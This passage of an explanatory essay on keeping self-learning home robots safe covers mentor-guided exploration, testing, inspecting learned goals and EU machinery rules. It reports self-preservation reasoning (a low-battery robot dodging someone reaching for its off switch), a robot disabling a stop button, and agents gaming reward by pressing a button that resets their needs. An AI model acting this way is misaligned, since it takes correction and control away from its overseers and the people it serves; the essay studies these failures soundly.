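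Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploring to a mentor. When Mentee estimates that exploring would teach it a lot, it is more likely to hand control to the mentor and watch. When it keeps control, it takes the action it currently estimates will earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing agents that explore everything.

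A mentor who only stops the robot when it is about to do something dangerous would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise the danger. They designed Mentee for cases where people avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. The old man has never put a hot pan on a plastic tray balanced on a radiator, and he might not see the problem until it was too late to stop the robot. A robot that explored only by letting him take over would be unlikely to try it.

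The theory requires Mentee to hold beliefs about every computable environment, so a real robot could only approximate Mentee. Such a robot would also learn mostly what people already do with their own bodies. Supporters of developmental robotics wanted robots to discover what their unfamiliar bodies could do, and Mentee gives up much of that discovery for safety.

Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, taught a robot arm to dodge before teaching it anything else. Then, while the arm learned to reach for targets or play with a basketball, the system estimated the risk of each movement and replaced it with a dodge if the risk was too high. The estimates were best when a physics simulation ran in the background and the obstacles moved predictably, but an old man getting out of his chair may move less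 predictably.

Robots that learn caution can still have many accidents. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested a recovery controller that took over when a simulated walking robot was about to fall. The controller rescued the robot from 97 per cent of a set of positions in which it would otherwise have fallen, but the robot still fell about 9,600 times on average during 8 million training steps. The paper says the method reduces falls but does not replace human supervision, emergency stops, hardware safety mechanisms or formal validation.

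### Reading what a robot has learned

A robot that hurt no one during training may still have acquired goals that its engineers don't know about. In a schema network, a new skill can change the value of other learned goals, so engineers have to check the goals in combination and recheck them after the robot learns something new.

Explicit nodes do help with this because they give an engineer a list of goals to compare, which a large neural network doesn't have. The engineer can trace the desirability back from the charger and compare this week's network with last week's. If the value of "camera turned away" has gone from 0 to 0.4, the engineer will see the change, even without yet knowing why it happened.

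But some nodes have no names. McCauley's network creates synthetic items, as Drescher's program did, and an engineer would have to work out what each one stood for from the circumstances in which it was on. If the designer connects a vision-language model to the network, the item "person hurt" will have a name, but the reasons it switches on will be hidden inside the model.

To keep the network small, McCauley also had it remove nodes that have proved wrong or that it very rarely uses. The robot might learn from one bad accident that a certain turn near the stairs makes the man fall, and then lose that schema because the situation hasn't come up again. The robot would become more dangerous, and the engineer would find no trace of what it had learned.

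Reading the values also doesn't always reveal which action the robot will choose. A node passes its activation on only if the activation is above a threshold, and the network's limit on total activation can push it below. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a node that makes the robot slow down near the man has an activation of 0.55. If the telephone rings and the total activation rises to 25 with a limit of 20, this node drops to 0.44 and stops passing activation on. The robot might then speed up near the man because the telephone rang, even though the network contains no link between the two.

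Researchers have made some progress in inspecting large neural networks. In 2024, a team at the AI company Anthropic found millions of patterns in one of its language models that matched recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening individual patterns. Such a search can reveal concepts that engineers would otherwise miss, but it can't show that they have found them all. A schema network is probably easier to inspect than a neural network with the same knowledge. However, nobody has yet built a schema network with enough knowledge for a fair comparison, and Foner and Maes found even a few thousand schemas tedious to check.

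Any design can be tested, but it takes a lot of tests to rule out rare behaviour. If a robot passes the daughter's handbag 300 times without opening it, the engineer can be fairly confident only that its chance of opening the bag is below 1 in 100 each time. A robot with a 1 in 100 chance would get through all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time. If it passed the bag a hundred times a day, it could still open it on about six days in ten. The calculation also assumes that the robot doesn't change and that the tests resemble its daily life, including the hours when the man is asleep.

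### A full battery and the off switch

If a test reveals a bad goal, someone has to be able to stop the robot and change the goal. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to prevent this. Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring the man his tea at four o'clock. If someone switches it off at three, he won't get his tea, so the robot has a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't fear anything or value its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its battery charged and to hold on to the last clean cup.

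The argument applies only if the robot can foresee what the switch does, can do something about it, and expects to gain more by running than by being off. The last condition may fail for a robot whose needs can be satisfied.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, works out how much reward such a robot can collect when each reward is a fall in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The rises and falls mostly cancel out, which leaves

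total future reward = present drive − average future drive

where the average gives more weight to the near future. The total can therefore never be larger than the present drive.

If being off brings no reward and no penalty, the robot has a reason to stay on only when it expects its needs to be less severe later than they are now. For simplicity, suppose that the robot whose drive is the square of its battery shortfall will have an average drive of 0.04 from now on if it keeps running.

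| Battery when the man reaches for the switch | Present drive | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.04 |

A robot with a low battery has a reason to dodge a person reaching for its off switch until it has charged. A fully charged robot would be slightly better off if the person switched it off, because its needs can only get worse while it stays on. The result changes if the robot always restarts with a flat battery, because being switched off then increases its need for charge. A designer who wants the robot to accept being switched off should therefore make sure that it keeps its charge while it is off.

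One motive that is never satisfied is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose the robot is also curious and expects a reward of 0.01 for learning progress at every step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. The discounted rewards add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so staying on is worth 0.96 even with a full battery. Developmental robots usually have some motive of this kind. A lasting wish to help the man would have the same effect.

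Needs that can be satisfied should also limit how much a robot wants to acquire. If its charger is out of order one day in a hundred, it has a reason to secure a second one. With two, it would be without power only one day in ten thousand. A third would help very little, so even a small penalty for taking things should stop the robot from seeking one. A robot rewarded for every unit of electricity it stores would have no such limit.

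### When the learner finds a shortcut

All of this describes the best possible policy for a given reward, but a robot may learn a different one. Metoyer tested whether this happens with a simulated agent that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned rewards for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs that grew over time: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. In some versions, it could press a button that reset all its needs to zero.

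The agent learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, it learned in none of the 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it.

Its reward favoured solving the task over this behaviour. The needs could bring in at most 0.75 in total, while an agent with the button could earn at least 1.46 by solving the task on every layout that Metoyer checked. The best policy was to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal, but the standard learning method failed to find it. The agent kept its needs low and otherwise acted almost at random, often picking up the key but seldom opening the door.

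Charging the agent for each press solved the problem in the first task:

| Cost of pressing the button | Runs in which the agent learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No button | 20 of 20 |

An agent with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, so it did better than an agent that could reset its own needs.

Some agents without the button fell into a different habit of repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. None of 20 agents did this when their needs returned slowly, but 18 of 20 did when their needs returned about five times as fast. This habit also earned them less than solving the task would have. It largely disappeared in the second task.

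The results give some support to the idea that bounded needs keep a machine from going to extremes, since the agent with the button was satisfied with very little. But a robot that finds an old man on the floor must do more than satisfy its own needs. The designer also has to know which actions to penalize, and nobody had listed turning the camera away as one of them.

The study used small grid worlds and one learning method. Metoyer reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses were wrong. The agents had no off switch, so the experiments don't test whether a satisfied robot would let someone turn it off. Metoyer cites benchmarks by Pihlakas and Pyykkö for agents with bounded needs, and adding an off switch to tests of this kind would be useful.

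### Selling a machine that keeps changing

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machines in the European Union will have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which seems to describe a robot that forms its own goals.

The manufacturer must assess the foreseeable risks that such a machine may develop after its sale as part of its intended evolution. The control system must not let the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also block any changes the machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, that could lead to a hazardous situation. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators clearly what it is going to do and why.

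The rules on stopping are just as strict. Nothing may impede a manual stop, and with a few exceptions the machine needs an emergency stop that works at all times. Heitzig and Potham's robot would not comply, because it disabled one of its buttons for the user's own good.

The requirement of a defined task is hard to apply to a self-motivated robot, because nobody defined its tasks. A manufacturer could define a broad one, such as helping around the house, but that would cover almost anything the robot did indoors. The purposes in Baldassarre and colleagues' framework might be more specific, since they specify what people want while leaving the robot to work out the rest.

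The regulation also gives engineers a reason to keep the safety system separate from the learning. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. When such a component is built into a machine, this requirement applies only to the component. A curious robot with a fixed stopping-distance filter would therefore seem to avoid the extra assessment, but one that relied on learned dodging for safety, like Kiemel and colleagues' arm, might need it.

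It is less clear what counts as self-evolving. Most AI systems learn during training and stay fixed once in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that what a system is capable of matters under the regulation, not only when it learns, so a frozen system might count too. The rules on "substantial modification" concern changes after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It is similarly unclear whether they apply when a robot learns to look away from the man's chair, since the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn but did not plan that particular behaviour.

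The regulation might not apply to the old man's robot. It exempts household appliances already covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot that carries lunch to the table might count as one. It also exempts machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, which would include many of today's developmental robots.

Until July 2026, a robot's safety system could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a camera system that detects people. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since removed most of this overlap. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery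 Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. They include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which matter more for a robot that keeps learning than for one that does not.

The Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving machines to record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. These records resemble the black boxes that Murphy and Woods wanted. But the regulation requires them only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and it gives the man's daughter no right to see them.

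Technical standards, which tell manufacturers in detail how to meet such requirements, are further along for factories than for homes. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, the EU recognised it in September 2026, though under the older law that the Machinery Regulation replaces. ANSI, the American standards body, says the standard does not cover robots used in places open to the public, children or non-working adults, such as service robots and consumer products, but adds that its safety principles can still be useful for other robots. A separate standard from 2014, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots and is closer to the old man's case.
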